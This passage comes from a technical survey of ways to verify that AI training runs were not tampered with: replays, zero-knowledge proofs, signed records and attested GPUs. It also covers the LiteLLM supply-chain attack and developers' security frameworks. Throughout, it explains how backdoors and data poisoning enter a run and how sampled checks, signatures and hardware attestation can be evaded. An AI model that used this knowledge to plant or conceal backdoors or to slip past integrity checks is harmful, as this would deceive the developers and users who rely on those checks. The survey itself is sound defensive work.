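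Nguyen and colleagues point out two easy mistakes in designing these checks. The first is to announce each chosen segment as training proceeds, up to a fixed total. After the last announcement, the trainer knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. The second is to check segments without confirming that each begins where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. SciCheck doesn't yet confirm this, so a trainer could show the verifier segments from an honest run and submit a different model.

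Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance accuse him of a similar swap with an image generator. Both OVIG and Liu and Sharma's system tie the final weights to the recorded history, so a team using either could have detected that the model came from somewhere else.

Only a full replay reliably catches an attacker who needs to tamper with just one step, and replaying the full run doubles the cost of training. Su and colleagues rely partly on deterrence instead. The training company pays a deposit and loses it if the run fails a check, and in their example a deposit of about $500 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. This may deter a company that would cheat to save money. It would not deter a government that wanted a backdoor in a leading model, and an insider might well accept a 1% risk of discovery.

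### When the declared procedure is already poisoned

A replay shows whether the machines followed the declared procedure, but not whether the declared data and code were clean. If the 250 documents were in the dataset when the trainer committed to it, the verifier will train on them too, get the same weights and pass the run.

SciCheck's replays caught every run with poisoned labels, but only because the verifier had a clean copy of the labels. If the scientist had poisoned the dataset before declaring it, the replays would have matched the original run. Draganov and colleagues' harmless-looking poisoned answers would also pass if they were in the dataset when it was declared.

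The same is true of code. A verifier who repeated some steps with a clean copy of PyTorch would have caught the change that Tian's colleagues describe. But if Tian had slipped it into the official training code and a reviewer had approved it, the replay would have run his version too. Liu and Sharma's system might have missed even the unofficial change, because it reruns the compiled program that the trainer supplies, and the outside verifier doesn't need to see what that program does.

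Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check that a run's starting weights look random. The test can detect when somebody has already trained the model for a few steps, but it would miss the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide in simple models' random numbers. This is another reason to have several people generate the random numbers jointly.

Replay makes it easier to search for poison because it ties the model to a particular set of files. If someone finds a poisoned web page a year after the run, the developer can use Liu and Sharma's records to check whether that text was in any batch, although the lookup finds only exact copies. The developer can also ask a second team to examine the declared code and data, knowing that the run used these files except in any altered steps that the random checks missed. The team can read the code, but 15.6 trillion tokens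 of text are too many to read, so it must rely on the same imperfect filters as everyone else to check the data.

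## Cryptographic proofs that training was done as declared

To replay training steps, an outsider needs the developer's data and weights, and enough processors to run the model. Liu and Sharma's signed records remove that need, but the outsider must trust a program that runs on the developer's own machines. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer (the prover) publishes commitments to its data and weights and produces a proof for each training step. Anyone can check each proof in less than a minute, without seeing the data or weights or trusting the machine that made it.

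These proofs could also protect a developer from its own staff. Someone with administrator rights over the whole cluster could block a proof but couldn't produce a valid one for a step that departed from the declared procedure. If the declared data were already poisoned, the proof would still be valid, just as a replay of the training would still match.

### Turning a training step into a proof

The prover first writes the step as a list of equations, called constraints. Take a model with a single weight, w = 3, that predicts w·x. It trains on one example, x = 2, for which the correct answer is t = 5. With a step size of 1, the constraints are

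p = w·x,  e = p − t,  g = e·x,  w′ = w − g.

The prediction p is 6, the error e is 1, the gradient g is 2 and the new weight w′ is 1. A prover who claimed a new weight of 2 could not satisfy all four equations. One of Llama's training steps took about 4×10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, so the list of equations for it would be enormous.

Next, the prover commits to every number in the list, including intermediate ones such as p, e and g. Checking the constraints one by one would take the verifier as long as training, so it uses random numbers to test many together. ByteDance's checksum example shows why the randomness matters. The row (1, 2) times a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives (19, 22), and an attacker could substitute (18, 23), which has the same total. Suppose instead that the verifier waits until the prover has committed to its answer, then multiplies the two entries by random numbers,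 say 3 and 10, and adds the results. The correct row gives 19×3 + 22×10 = 277, and the false one gives 284. The verifier can find the correct weighted total without multiplying the matrices, which saves a great deal of work when they are large. It weights and adds the entries in each row of the second matrix in the same way, which gives 75 and 101, then computes 1×75 + 2×101 = 277.

Most proofs for large models use a more elaborate version called the sumcheck protocol. It takes n short exchanges to reduce a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to a claim about one random combination of the committed numbers. The prover can then prove this last claim without revealing the numbers. A false step has a negligible chance of passing, so a forger can't exploit an error tolerance as he could with Proof-of-Learning.

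Some functions in a neural network can't easily be written as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover usually shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

### What provers have managed so far

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved complete updates of an eight-layer image classifier with about 10 million weights. Each update used 64 images and took less than a second to prove. The network used ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Instead of using a table, the prover commits to the size of each number and to a bit that is 1 if the number is positive and 0 if it is negative. Multiplying the two gives ReLU's output. For −3, the size is 3 and the bit is 0, so the output is 0.

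*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) needed 882 seconds per update for an image classifier of almost the same size. The two systems used different networks and different kinds of proof, so the times aren't directly comparable.

For language models, no one has yet gone beyond proving fine-tuning. In *zkLoRA*, later renamed VeriLoRA, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the forward pass, backward pass and update for LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. The system took about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights on a single A100, a GPU from 2020.

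In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) again timed VeriLoRA, which Wang helped design, on texts of 2,048 tokens. A step took 253 seconds with 7 billion weights and 327 seconds with 13 billion. They reported that the 253-second step took 11,100 times as long as an ordinary one. That seems too high, because it implies an ordinary step of 0.023 seconds, and an A100 at its top rated speed would need about four times that long for the forward pass alone. The roughly thousandfold slowdown that VeriLoRA's designers reported is more plausible.

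Other systems prove a property of the finished model, so the computation they need doesn't depend on the number of training steps. In 2025, Tan and colleagues showed how to prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its data. Their method works only for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and training a language model isn't convex.

In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on that text. Judging from timings of the separate operations, a proof for 512 tokens would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. But a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text contained the trigger.

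| System | What it proves | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One full update on 64 images | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full update | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Llama had 31 times as many weights as the larger model in the VeriLoRA test, and each of its training steps used about 8,000 times as much text. If proving time grew in proportion to both, a single GPU would need two and a half years to prove one Llama step. The 16,384 GPUs used to train Llama would together need about 80 minutes per step. At that rate, proving the run's million steps would take roughly 150 years. This estimate is rough. In tests, proving time has grown more slowly than model size, so the true figure could be several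 times lower, but pretraining changes every weight, which makes each step harder to prove than a LoRA step.

Proofs may also get faster. A system from 2024 took about 0.39 seconds per token to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a text correctly. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, about 20 times as fast, though on a newer GPU. Nobody has reported a similar gain for training.

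### Why the proofs cost so much

Such proofs are difficult partly because they use different arithmetic from GPUs. Proofs work in a finite field (whole numbers modulo a large prime), where every sum is exact, while GPUs round their results. In the earlier example with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 came to 1,000 or 1,010. In a finite field it is always 1,008, so the proof would fail even if the GPU had run the computation as declared.

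Existing systems convert the model to whole numbers and prove that the whole-number computation was done correctly. Its results differ slightly from what the GPUs would normally compute, and over a million steps the two sets of weights would drift far apart. A developer could train in whole-number arithmetic from the start, but Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether the model would be as accurate.

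The other difficulty is the amount of extra work. GPUs are good at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The prover also has to handle every intermediate value. For one LoRA step of a model with 7 billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because it handles one layer at a time. Engineering can't always reduce this overhead. When Xia and colleagues made four successive changes to another prover, some steps got faster and others slower, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

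Sceptics have concluded that these proofs are impractical for frontier training. Shavit wrote in 2023 that the proofs couldn't efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They also objected that proofs would reveal the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) similarly points out that the verifier needs the training procedure to check the proof, but that this procedure is often a trade secret.

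### A proposal to prove samples of a run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) accept these criticisms of existing systems but argue that a different design would avoid them. They want governments to be able to check how much computing power a developer has used, but the design would also detect some kinds of insider tampering.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a private description of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. An auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete step on them.
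2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results in every layer. With Llama's 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step. The developer publishes them in a chain.
3. Devices called network taps, attached to the cables between servers, record hashes of the traffic.
4. Once the chain is final, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps and which numbers to check. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats those steps and gives the numbers privately to a proof program.
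5. The program checks that each number matches the root published during training and that the declared operation produces it. If the number travelled between servers, the program also checks it against the tap's record. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

Earlier systems such as VeriML also proved randomly chosen steps, so the taps are more distinctive than the sampling. Without them, every record would come from the developer's own machines, and whoever controlled those machines could invent a consistent record of one run while the cluster carried out another. A passive tap accepts no commands from the cluster, so an insider can't edit its record by logging in to a server. It also counts the exchanges between servers, which would reveal any extra training steps without the need for a cryptographic proof.

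Peigné and colleagues want the auditor to own the taps. As a stopgap, they suggest network cards that sign their own records, which are easier to install but require trust in their firmware and supply chain. A developer worried about insiders would need to give control of the taps to people who have no access to the cluster.

To handle rounding, the proof program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks every multiplication and addition against the standard rounding rules. Each multiplication and addition together take about 90 constraints. The shortcut with random multipliers no longer works, because rounding makes the two ways of computing the total disagree slightly. Instead, the program recomputes randomly chosen matrix entries in full. If 1% of the entries are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries will miss the error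 with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check will miss it more than 99% of the time.

These proofs could catch some tampering that a replay would miss. A replay that loads the same altered copy of PyTorch as the training run will reproduce the run's false results. The proof program defines each operation itself, so widespread errors would make the proof fail. The program could also run a public filter on random samples of the dataset and prove that the share of flagged documents is below some limit, although this would be very unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents among billions.

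### Estimated costs and missing pieces

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their system would add 2–10% to the cost of a run like Llama's. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic repeatable, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in their test of a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. ByteDance reports almost no slowdown, so that part of the estimate may be too high. But Peigné and colleagues' test did not include tensor parallelism, which Llama's training used within each server. For that traffic, the repeatable settings they tried cut network speed by 64% or 89%, and they propose writing new software to avoid the loss.

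The proofs themselves would cost an estimated $326,000 for a $100 million run. That would pay for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and ten proofs of complete steps. Proving each complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

However, the calculation assumes 2,048 tokens per step, whereas one of Llama's training steps processed 16 million. An auditor would have to use much larger proofs or check only a small part of each chosen step.

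Sampling steps can also miss tampering. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that a single, carefully chosen bad step would probably escape. If the auditor checked 1,000 of Llama's million steps, the chance of catching it would be at most 0.1%. An insider who spread 250 undeclared documents over 250 steps would have at most a 22% chance of being caught. The design gets around Baker and colleagues' estimate by giving up the near-certainty of a proof that covers every operation.

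It addresses the objection about secrecy by showing the auditor only a hash of the training description. But an auditor who can't read the description can't check it for a malicious loss function, so someone inside the company would still have to review it.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, or reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Peigné and colleagues note that both are increasingly important at the frontier. The design would also need further work to cover runs spread over several data centres. And the taps can't record traffic within a server, so there would be no independent record of the partial results that Llama's processors exchanged there.

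Peigné and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They consider the backward pass the riskiest part. Sun and colleagues proved the backward pass in whole-number arithmetic, but nobody has yet proved it with the GPUs' own rounding for a language model, even one with only a million weights.

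The taps aren't ready either. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and there is no standard way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design that commits to a model's numbers as they cross the network.

A proof could fail because of tampering or because a faulty chip produced wrong numbers. Peigné and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent faults in a run of 10 million GPU-hours, enough that an insider could easily pass off tampering as a chip fault. At the rates Meta and ByteDance measured, the same run would have only about three to five, few enough for the developer to investigate each one.

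## Signed records and attested hardware

Cryptographic proofs for frontier training are years away, but developers can already use two tools that require less computation. They can sign every file that enters or leaves a run, so that later changes can be detected. They can also train on processors that report which software they have loaded, with the reports designed so that the machines' administrators can't forge them. Signatures require trust in whoever holds the signing key, and the processors' reports require trust in the chip's maker.

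A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a file's hash and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Unlike a hash alone, a signature also shows whose key was used to sign the file.

### From source data to released weights

In a fully signed run, the signature at each stage would also cover the hashes of that stage's input files. An inspector could then trace the released weights back to particular data and code.

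| Signed item | What the signature proves | Who would normally hold the key | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest of collected data (a list of files with their hashes and sources) | The crawler saved these files | Data team | Some pages were already poisoned |
| Manifest of filtered data | The team says this output came from that input | Data team | Someone exempted chosen documents from the filter |
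| Source code | Named reviewers approved this version | Reviewers | They missed a malicious line |
| Compiled program | The build system produced this file | Build system | Someone gave the build system different source code |
| Checkpoint | The training program saved these weights | Training machines | An administrator used the machines' key |
| Released weights | The release team approved this model | Release team | The model came from another run |

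Some data can be signed before they reach the developer. Under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media come from, some cameras sign each photograph together with the time and place. But cropping the picture invalidates the camera's signature. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* notes that the editing software must then sign the new version, so anyone who relies on the picture has to trust that software. Training data have the same problem, because developers filter, trim and reformat nearly everything they collect. According to the 2025 paper, existing pipelines could not fully verify this stage, and nobody had yet built a pipeline verifiable from end to end.

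Compiled programs need a further check. Reviewers read source code, but the machines run a program that a build system compiles from it, and whoever controls the build system can add code that no reviewer saw. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. A second team can then compile the source on its own machines and compare hashes, so an attacker would have to corrupt both build systems.

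A checkpoint's signature should also cover the step number and the hash of the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, an attacker could make the run load an old checkpoint, or one from another run, and the signature would still be valid.

Because attackers sometimes steal keys, it also helps to record every signature in an append-only log. The log's keeper adds each signature to a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. Given two roots and a short list of hashes, anyone can check that the newer log contains the older one unchanged. If programs refuse any file whose signature isn't in the log, a thief can't use a stolen key without leaving an entry that the key's owner might notice.

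### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs one interface to models from more than 100 providers. An attack on it in October 2026 shows how little a signature can prove. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account.

In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for AI coding agents. The company soon removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get into the system and found an access token for the account that owned all the company's code repositories. The attacker then used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

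The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

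LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version on 21 October. That version stole passwords and keys and let outsiders run code on the victim's machine. The company froze the release on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, after about an hour and 45 minutes. It took nearly an hour longer to remove the copies from its other public registries.

The signature correctly showed that LiteLLM's pipeline had produced the file, but not that the pipeline had used LiteLLM's code. If LiteLLM's builds were reproducible, a second team could have exposed the attack by compiling the official source and finding that the result differed from the released file. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no long-lived key to steal, although the October attacker didn't need to steal one.

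LiteLLM had already rebuilt its release pipeline after an attack in March. The attackers had published two malicious versions without breaking into the source repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reported that the versions stayed up for about 40 minutes. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building AI agents and released two versions in about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026).

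An AI developer can avoid most attacks of this kind by installing only packages whose hashes are on its approved list. Waiting a few days before approving a new version would have avoided all three malicious LiteLLM releases. The list offers less protection against an insider, who may be able to edit it.

### Swapping the weights

In a swap attack, someone replaces the legitimate weights with those of another model. An insider could copy the finished model, fine-tune a backdoor into the copy, and save it over the original. Every check on the data and the training run would still pass, because those checks cover only how the original model was made.

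To prevent an attacker from substituting another model, the program that loads the weights can hash them and compare the result with the hash that the release team signed. The program should hash the copy it has already read into protected memory, because an attacker could change a file on disk after the program checks it and before the program uses it. The attacker can't give another model the same hash, so he must sign the new model, replace the public key that the loading program trusts, or disable the check.

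The same check works during training, when a run reloads a checkpoint after a crash. But if the signing key is stored on the training machines' disks, their administrators can use it to sign altered weights. A separate security device can stop them from copying the key, but they can still get altered weights signed if the device signs whatever a logged-in user submits. The key should therefore be available only to the approved training program, a restriction that attested hardware is designed to enforce.

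### How a machine proves what it is running

A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the computer's administrators never receive. Intel and AMD make processors with this feature. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of Nvidia's design from experiments, patents and the open parts of Nvidia's software. When the GPU is used with an Intel confidential virtual machine, the design works roughly as follows.

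1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor's trusted software hashes the machine's image, the file that contains its operating system and programs. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its own firmware before running it.
2. Every GPU has a unique secret that Nvidia burned into the chip. The GPU combines a secret in the chip with measurements of the firmware to make a key for signing reports.
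3. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on shared keys and use them to encrypt the data that pass between them. The GPU also blocks the host computer from reading its protected memory.
4. The GPU signs a report of its firmware and configuration. A program in the virtual machine checks that the signature traces back to Nvidia and compares the report with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
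5. The processor produces a report that includes the hash of the virtual machine's image and a fresh number chosen by the person asking, so that nobody can reuse an old report. A separate protected program signs it.
6. A key server compares the reports with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the virtual machine the keys it needs.

The last step follows the design that *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) proposes for whole clusters, in which the keys that decrypt model weights exist only in encrypted memory. A developer could release the checkpoint-signing key in the same way.

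This would have made it much harder to carry out the tampering that Tian Keyu's former ByteDance colleagues allege. If the cluster's copy of PyTorch had been part of the measured image, altering it would have changed the image's hash, and the machine would not have received its keys. But the measurement at launch doesn't cover a library that the machine loads later from a shared disk, so C8s also checks each container (a packaged program with its libraries) against a signed list before running it.

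### Attesting what happened to the data

A report about the software doesn't show which data the software processed. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds this information, built with an Intel confidential virtual machine and one H100. For a training run, the system hashes the dataset, the settings, the model's architecture, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished weights, and includes the hashes in the processor's signed report. It can produce similar reports for filtering a dataset, fine-tuning a model, testing a model or answering a user's question.

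An inspector can link these reports. If the output hash in a filtering report matches the input hash in a training report, the model trained on the data that came out of that filter. The inspector doesn't need to see the data or the weights, or rely on the data team's account of what the filter did.

Large datasets make this harder because they don't fit in protected memory. If PAL\*M hashed a dataset on an ordinary disk before training, an insider could change the files afterwards. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, so PAL\*M combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

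H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q.

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h turns the record and its position into a number, and q is a large prime. If q is 101 and h gives 2, 3 and 5 for three records, H is 30. If an insider swaps the last record for one that gives 7, H becomes 42. Including the position in h also reveals an attempt to deliver record 7 when the program asked for record 3.

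PAL\*M would therefore catch somebody who swapped the training files after filtering, even if the swap lasted only one step. The random replays described earlier would usually miss such a brief change.

### What the protection costs

PAL\*M's hashing adds to the slowdown from running in a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from the virtual machine alone in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Their employer, Confidential.ai, develops confidential-computing software, so it has an interest in low figures, but they also report unfavourable results. The table gives extra time for training and for all the PAL\*M results, and lost throughput for the other inference results.

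| Workload | Source of the overhead | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | | |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, one H100 | PAL\*M, data on disk | 6% |
| Fine-tuning models with 4–8 billion weights, one H100 | PAL\*M, data on disk | 1–2% |
| 41 billion weights, eight B200s | Confidential mode | 13% |
| The same model with 8-bit arithmetic | Confidential mode | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion weights, eight B200s | Confidential mode | 11% |
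| **Inference** | | |
| Sessions of 50 questions, 4–8 billion weights, one H100 | PAL\*M | 4–13% |
| 8 billion weights, one B200, standard software | Confidential mode | 34–39% |
| 72 billion weights, one B200, modified software | Confidential mode | Usually about 1% or less |
| 229 billion weights, four or eight B200s, modified software | Confidential mode | 1.5–3% |

Confidential mode barely slows the GPUs' arithmetic. During training, most of the extra time comes from encrypting the data the GPUs send each other, so better software can't remove it. During inference, standard software makes the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the main processor over a slow encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid removed most of this delay by moving the transfer to a separate thread. The slowdown is greater for short answers, reaching 14% when the 229-billion-weight model generated only 256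 tokens.

PAL\*M needs about 2.4 milliseconds to hash each record, whatever the program does with it. This adds little to training time but made preprocessing take 60% longer. At this speed, hashing 15.6 billion documents, roughly the amount in Llama's training data, would take one processor core on each of the run's 2,048 servers about five hours. Hashing the model to check for swapped weights is also manageable. PAL\*M took about 27 seconds to hash a model with 8 billion weights, so hashing Llama's 810 gigabytes on one core would take about 24 minutes. Several servers could each hash part of the model and combine the results in a Merkle tree.

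None of these measurements comes from a cluster. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one GPU and leave distributed training to future work. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers. That traffic could be a serious problem because confidential mode stops GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network card, as they normally can. The data must instead pass through the main processor over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second.

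In a run like Llama's, each GPU would have to send about 13 gigabytes per step to average the gradients. At that speed, this would take at least 1.3 seconds of a roughly five-second step, although some of it could overlap with computation. A newer standard would let the GPU and network card communicate directly within the protected area, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested don't support it yet.

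Developers with older GPUs have fewer options, because Nvidia's A100 and earlier GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) leaves such GPUs unprotected and has a confidential virtual machine on the main processor repeat some of their calculations. The method is designed for differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that the model reveals little about any one person's data. It added 4.4–14.9% to training time on language tasks, whereas doing everything on the protected processor took eight to nine times as long as ordinary GPU training.

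This method is much better suited to catching a company that skimps on privacy than an insider who plants a backdoor. Ge and colleagues designed the checks for attackers who alter at least 50 steps because, in their tests, a cheating company gained little from altering fewer. An insider might be able to plant a backdoor by altering fewer than 50.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Gu and colleagues looked for ways that someone who controls the host computer could get around the H100's protection. The driver sends commands to the GPU through memory that the host can read and change. Nvidia encrypts the commands but not most of the information about them, so an attacker can follow what the driver is doing. The attacker could also alter the pointers that mark the next command to read, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

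Researchers also scanned the Nvidia GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings. In confidential mode, all but 1,042 of the roughly four million locations returned zero. Nobody outside Nvidia can easily tell what those 1,042 do, because the company hasn't published their specifications. Much of the firmware is also closed, so an outsider can confirm that a GPU is running Nvidia's approved firmware but can't check whether that firmware is safe.

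These findings don't amount to a working attack on a training run. Gu and colleagues, who reported them to Nvidia, did not show that an attacker could read a model's weights or make chosen changes to its gradients. They tested only a single GPU, so their results give little evidence about the extra connections in a large cluster.

Physical attacks have done more damage. In TEE.fail (2025), researchers attached a probe to the connection between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that approved software is running in a protected machine. Asad and colleagues name Battering RAM (2025) and BadRAM (2024) as other attacks that require physical access to the hardware.

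Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. PAL\*M and C8s aren't designed to withstand them either. In April 2026, Asad and colleagues still described current designs as vulnerable to anyone with physical access to a running machine.

### What an insider at the data centre could do

Attested hardware would seriously hinder an administrator who works remotely. Root access to the host computer would no longer let him read the weights in memory, change a gradient or use the checkpoint-signing key. He could still shut machines down or delete files, because the hardware doesn't guarantee that a job will keep running. Tian admits to stopping another intern's jobs, and attestation would not necessarily have prevented that.

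A technician who can open a server is much more dangerous. C8s's protections depend on whoever houses and cables the machines not attacking them physically. In a public cloud, this is usually the company that also runs the host software, which C8s treats as untrusted. A developer that rents its cluster would therefore be protected from the cloud company's remote administrators but not from its technicians.

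The damage from a single compromised machine depends on what its keys allow an attacker to do. If the key server gives every training machine the same signing key, a technician who breaks the protection on one server can sign any weights he likes. A safer system would give each machine its own key, keep a list of the processors that belong to the run, and accept a checkpoint only if machines in several locations had signed it. The technician could still falsify one machine's work, but he would need accomplices or access to other sites to replace the whole model.

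### Approved code can still be malicious

The key server checks software against a list of trusted hashes, so someone must add a new hash whenever engineers change the training code. An insider who can edit the list can approve his own program. Requiring a second person's approval makes this harder, but that person still has to notice what is wrong with the code.

Attestation identifies the code that ran, but it doesn't detect malicious code that a reviewer missed. Suppose an engineer adds a line to the loss function that rewards the model for obeying a secret phrase, and the reviewer misses it. A second team compiles the code and gets the same file. The build system signs it, the processor reports the correct hash, and the key server releases the keys.

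## What AI developers do today and which attacks remain open

Signatures and attested hardware don't show whether the code they protect is safe, so security still depends heavily on who is allowed to change a training run, who must approve the change and who checks the approvers. Companies publish little about these controls, and most of what outsiders know comes from developers' safety frameworks, which describe the risks they plan for.

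### What five developers have promised

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic defines the aim of its security work as "preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models".

Anthropic's position on insiders has changed. The 2025 version of its main safety policy promised protection against staff in general but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. These people are the best placed to alter a checkpoint. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against them, up to and including the chief executive.

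The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has a section on external review of the company's risk reports. But a reviewer may learn from a report which controls exist without finding out whether an administrator has bypassed them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has chapters on managing security risks and on input from external experts. Its risk tiers cover harms that a model might cause through cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tampering with the model is not a separate category. The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised an older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The post called for transparent external audits and a statement of which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand, and said that OpenAI had declined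 to share security incidents in the past.

The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI focused on theft. Google DeepMind set security levels for keeping its model weights from leaving the company. Meta promised to give only a small number of experts access to its most dangerous models, and to protect those models from hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI, now part of SpaceX, aimed to stop motivated attackers without government backing from stealing critical information about its models. All three have since promised an outside check by signing a White House accord, described below.

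Developers have also disclosed a few specific controls. Anthropic said in 2025 that nobody could get access to its model weights without a second person's authorisation. OpenAI described a similar rule in 2024 for the storage holding its research weights, and said that changes to the code that sets up its research infrastructure needed several approvals. Both companies presented these controls mainly as protection against theft, though OpenAI's rule on code changes would also hinder someone trying to alter a training run.

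### Security levels for theft, and for tampering

The most widely used scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
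| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach the fifth level without government help. Since 2025, a group called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what that level would involve, including staff vetting and supply chain security.

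RAND's scale deals with theft, and a company could do well on it while remaining easy to tamper with. Stealing a model of Llama's size requires moving 810 gigabytes out of the company, so a limit on outgoing traffic is a good defence. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take up only about a megabyte and can be collected with other web data, so a developer at level 5 might still train on them.

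Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity, their word for freedom from tampering, has no framework equivalent to RAND's. They say nobody has mapped the threats, defined security levels or given concrete guidance.

Parts of a framework for protecting AI training from tampering already exist. MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, which includes data poisoning. In 2025, American security agencies and their partners published advice on protecting AI training data with signatures and records of origin. The software industry has a set of levels called SLSA for protecting programs from tampering while they are built. At the highest build level, the people who submit a program can't access the key that signs it. Forethought's Plans A, B and C also rank developers by how well they can rule out tampering.

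However, ATLAS has no levels, SLSA was designed for software and not for training data, and Forethought's three plans organise research but don't include a checklist that an auditor could use. A narrower form of Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore seems right, namely that none of these specifies which controls, across a whole training run, would stop a given kind of insider.

### Controls on people

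Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access that the current task requires and loses it afterwards. Someone who works on the data loader needs to read the training files but not change them. Wang, the engineer who deleted 89 terabytes in Beijing, no longer had permission to use the old cluster, but nobody had disabled his login.

Software companies often require two-person approval for code changes, so an insider has to find an accomplice or fool a colleague. Banerjee and Aarne propose extending this rule to every change in a training dataset, every update to a data filter and every release of a new model. They also want a record of who approved each release and which tests it had passed.

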